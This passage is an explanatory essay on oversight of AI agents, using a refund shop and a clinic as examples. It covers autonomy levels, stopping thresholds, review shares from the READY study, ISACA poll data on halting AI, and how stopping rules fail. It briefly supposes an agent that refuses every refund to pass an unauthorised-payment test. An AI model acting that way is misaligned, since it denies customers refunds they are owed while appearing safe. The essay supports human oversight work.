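A stopping rule can apply to only part of a deployment. Gartner's *Applying Uniform Governance Across AI Agents* (2026) sorts agents into four levels of autonomy and recommends stronger controls at each higher level. Gartner argues that firms that treat every agent alike either delay simple ones or put too few limits on powerful ones.

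The table applies Gartner's levels to the refund shop. The permissions and controls follow Gartner, but the evidence for moving up or down a level is an example of what the shop could require.

| Level | What the agent may do | Evidence that opens the level | Evidence that closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Read orders and policies for a clerk | Access works only for the data it needs | It reaches data outside that scope |
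| Advise | Draft a refund decision, which the clerk carries out | Accurate answers on past requests it has not seen | Clerks correct more drafts than the agreed limit |
| Act with approval | Pay a refund after a clerk approves it | Drafts meet the agreed limit, and a trial halt works | Clerks approve too many planted errors |
| Act autonomously | Pay refunds of up to $50, with people checking samples | 3,000 proposed payments in a row with no serious unauthorised one | The serious-action limit, or one event on the short list |

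For the last step, the shop should count what the agent proposed before a clerk intervened. If clerks blocked ten bad payments, those errors would not reach customers or the accounts, but the agent would have failed the test. Gartner warns that approvals can weaken when people are rushed or tired of giving them. A falling rejection rate might therefore mean that the agent has improved or that the clerks have stopped reading, and the planted errors would help show which.

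Closing a level normally means moving the agent down one, so an autonomous agent would go back to asking for approval, though a serious event might require a full halt. Moving back up should require new evidence, or the agent could return with the same fault. Gartner offers no test of whether firms that use these levels have fewer incidents, so the scheme is best seen as a sensible way to organise controls.

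A firm can also loosen oversight as it gains experience. Suppose a clinic lets an AI prescribe acne treatments, but only from a short list of creams. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

The short list limits the harm a mistake can do, much as a refund limit does. Even if the physician finds no serious errors in the first 100 patients, the true error rate could be as high as 3 per cent, and after 500 clean cases it could still be 0.6 per cent. That may be tolerable for acne creams but much less so for drugs with dangerous side effects. The move at patient 100 is also a bigger step than it looks from the number alone, because a physician who reviews a prescription afterwards may find the mistake when the patient is already using the cream.

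Patient numbers measure the clinic's experience, not the AI's performance. The clinic also needs one error limit that blocks the next stage and another that restores the physician's prior approval. It might require no serious corrections in the first 100 cases before expanding, and restore prior approval after two harmful prescriptions. Once the physician checks only a sample, most errors will go unseen, so the clinic has to lower the second limit or enlarge the sample.

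### How much human review does an agent need?

*READY or Not* offers a way to use measurements to set the amount of review. Its main example is a clinical audit in which an agent reads a patient's record and answers a question, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent also states its confidence, and an oversight policy then determines which answers the hospital accepts and which go to a clinician.

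The researchers, mostly from the AI company Scale AI, used 750 cases to look for the cheapest policy that would bring each of 16 agent systems up to a reliability target. On their own, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8 and 72.5 per cent. For the systems to qualify at a target of 76 per cent, clinicians had to review 39.2 per cent of GPT-5.4's answers and 29.6 per cent of Sonnet 5's.

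How much review an agent needs depends on its accuracy and on whether the answers sent to a person are the wrong ones. If an agent is equally confident when right and wrong, the clinician wastes much of the review time on correct answers. At the shop's volume, the difference between the two systems would be 4,800 reviews a month, or 160 hours at two minutes each.

Both shares are higher than simple arithmetic would suggest. If clinicians corrected every error they saw, reviewing a random 13 per cent of Sonnet 5's answers would raise the average to 76 per cent. The shares are probably higher because READY requires statistical evidence that the combined system has met its target. With 300 cases held back for that check, the system would have to get about 80 per cent right to give 95 per cent confidence that its true rate was above 76 per cent.

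The method can also show that an agent isn't ready, if no policy under consideration meets the target. This is more useful than a general promise to keep humans involved, because it gives a firm a reason to hold back before an incident. But a 76 per cent target concerns ordinary mistakes. The shop would also need a separate limit on serious unauthorised actions, which READY allows for, and far more than 750 cases to test that limit.

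The saved cases can replace live ones only when people intervene after the agent has finished. If a clerk can correct the agent halfway through a refund, the correction changes what the agent does next, so the shop would have to rerun or simulate the whole exchange.

### Can the firm halt the agent?

A firm can set a good threshold for stopping an agent and still not know how to stop it. In ISACA's *Preview of AI Pulse Poll 2026* (2026), 56 per cent of respondents did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident, 32 per cent believed it would take no more than an hour, and 7 per cent said it would take longer. In a later ISACA release (2026), only 12 per cent said their organisation had a documented, regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI.

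At least a fifth of respondents therefore expected to halt a system within an hour, although they had no documented, regularly tested process for doing so. Their estimates may be right, but nobody has tested them often enough to confirm them.

The 56 per cent figure is easy to overstate. Among 681 European respondents, 59 per cent did not know how long a halt would take and 21 per cent thought half an hour would be enough. ISACA's *Most organisations cannot say how quickly they could halt an AI system* (2026) presents this as a finding about organisations, but an auditor may simply not know what the operations team can do. ISACA also sells training in AI governance. Still, it is a bad sign that so many people who check controls don't know whether this one works.

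Tamim Ahmed, writing for ISACA, lists what an organisation needs in a real incident, including clear ownership, authority to decide, fallback options and tested procedures. Ownership is often unclear. In the poll, 28 per cent said the board or executives would be responsible if an AI system caused harm, 18 per cent named the chief information or technology officer, and 20 per cent didn't know. The refund shop should name one person on each shift who can halt the agent without asking its manager. Naming a board member isn't enough, because being responsible for harm doesn't necessarily give someone the power to stop it.

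The owner also needs a reliable way to cut off the agent's access. The agent reaches the payment system with credentials, such as passwords or digital keys. Closing the chat window may leave queued payments running, but revoking the credentials at the payment system should block new ones. The agent needs its own credentials, because revoking an account it shares with the clerks would lock them out too. Some digital keys stay valid until they expire, even after they are revoked, so the shop has to check how long a revoked agent can go on paying.

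Then someone has to handle the customers. If a clerk needs five minutes to process a refund by hand, the shop would need about 25 full-time clerks to replace the agent at 50,000 requests a month. With only five, it would fall behind by about 1,300 requests a day. The owner would face great pressure to restart the agent before anyone had found the fault, which is one way a cheap expansion becomes hard to reverse.

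The fallback can be simpler than the agent. A fixed program could pay small refunds for undamaged returns while clerks handle the rest, or the agent could go back to drafting decisions for approval. Reviewing the drafts would still take about ten clerks, at two minutes per approval. Staff must also remember how to do the work, so the shop might have them process some requests by hand every week.

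The shop should test all this by halting the live agent on a quiet day and measuring the time from the alert to the agent's last action, since every hour's delay lets through about 70 more requests. It should also check what happened to half-finished refunds. A test with a copy of the system would be safer but might miss a forgotten credential or a clerk who didn't know the procedure.

### How stopping rules fail

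After an agent reaches a threshold, people can change the number or decide that an incident wasn't serious. If the shop reclassified a third of the serious actions, its chance of halting an agent at four times the tolerated rate would fall from 90 to 62 per cent. Liang's students show how tempting a near miss can be. The shop can reduce this risk by writing examples of serious actions into the rule and having someone who doesn't run the agent classify them. Any change to the rule should apply only to future tasks.

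Changing a threshold is sometimes justified. The first limit may have been a guess, or the shop may learn that half the counted incidents were harmless. But a manager who proposes a higher limit the day after the agent breaches the old one has a conflict of interest, and the agent can stay halted while somebody else considers the proposal.

A rule can also measure the wrong thing. An agent that refuses every refund will never make an unauthorised payment, so it would pass the shop's test while denying customers refunds they are owed. The shop would also need a limit on wrongful refusals, estimated by checking a sample of refused requests because many customers won't complain. Total harm can grow with the number of requests even if each rate stays within its limit, so the shop may also want to limit its monthly losses and those of its customers.

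The shop might also give the agent work that the rule doesn't cover. If the agent starts changing delivery addresses, a parcel sent to a thief won't count under a rule about refunds. If the refund limit rises, the old rule still applies, but each refund it allows can cost more. A practical safeguard is to tie the rule to the permission, so that the payment system refuses the higher limit until somebody has entered a new threshold, the evidence for it and the name of the person who can halt the agent.
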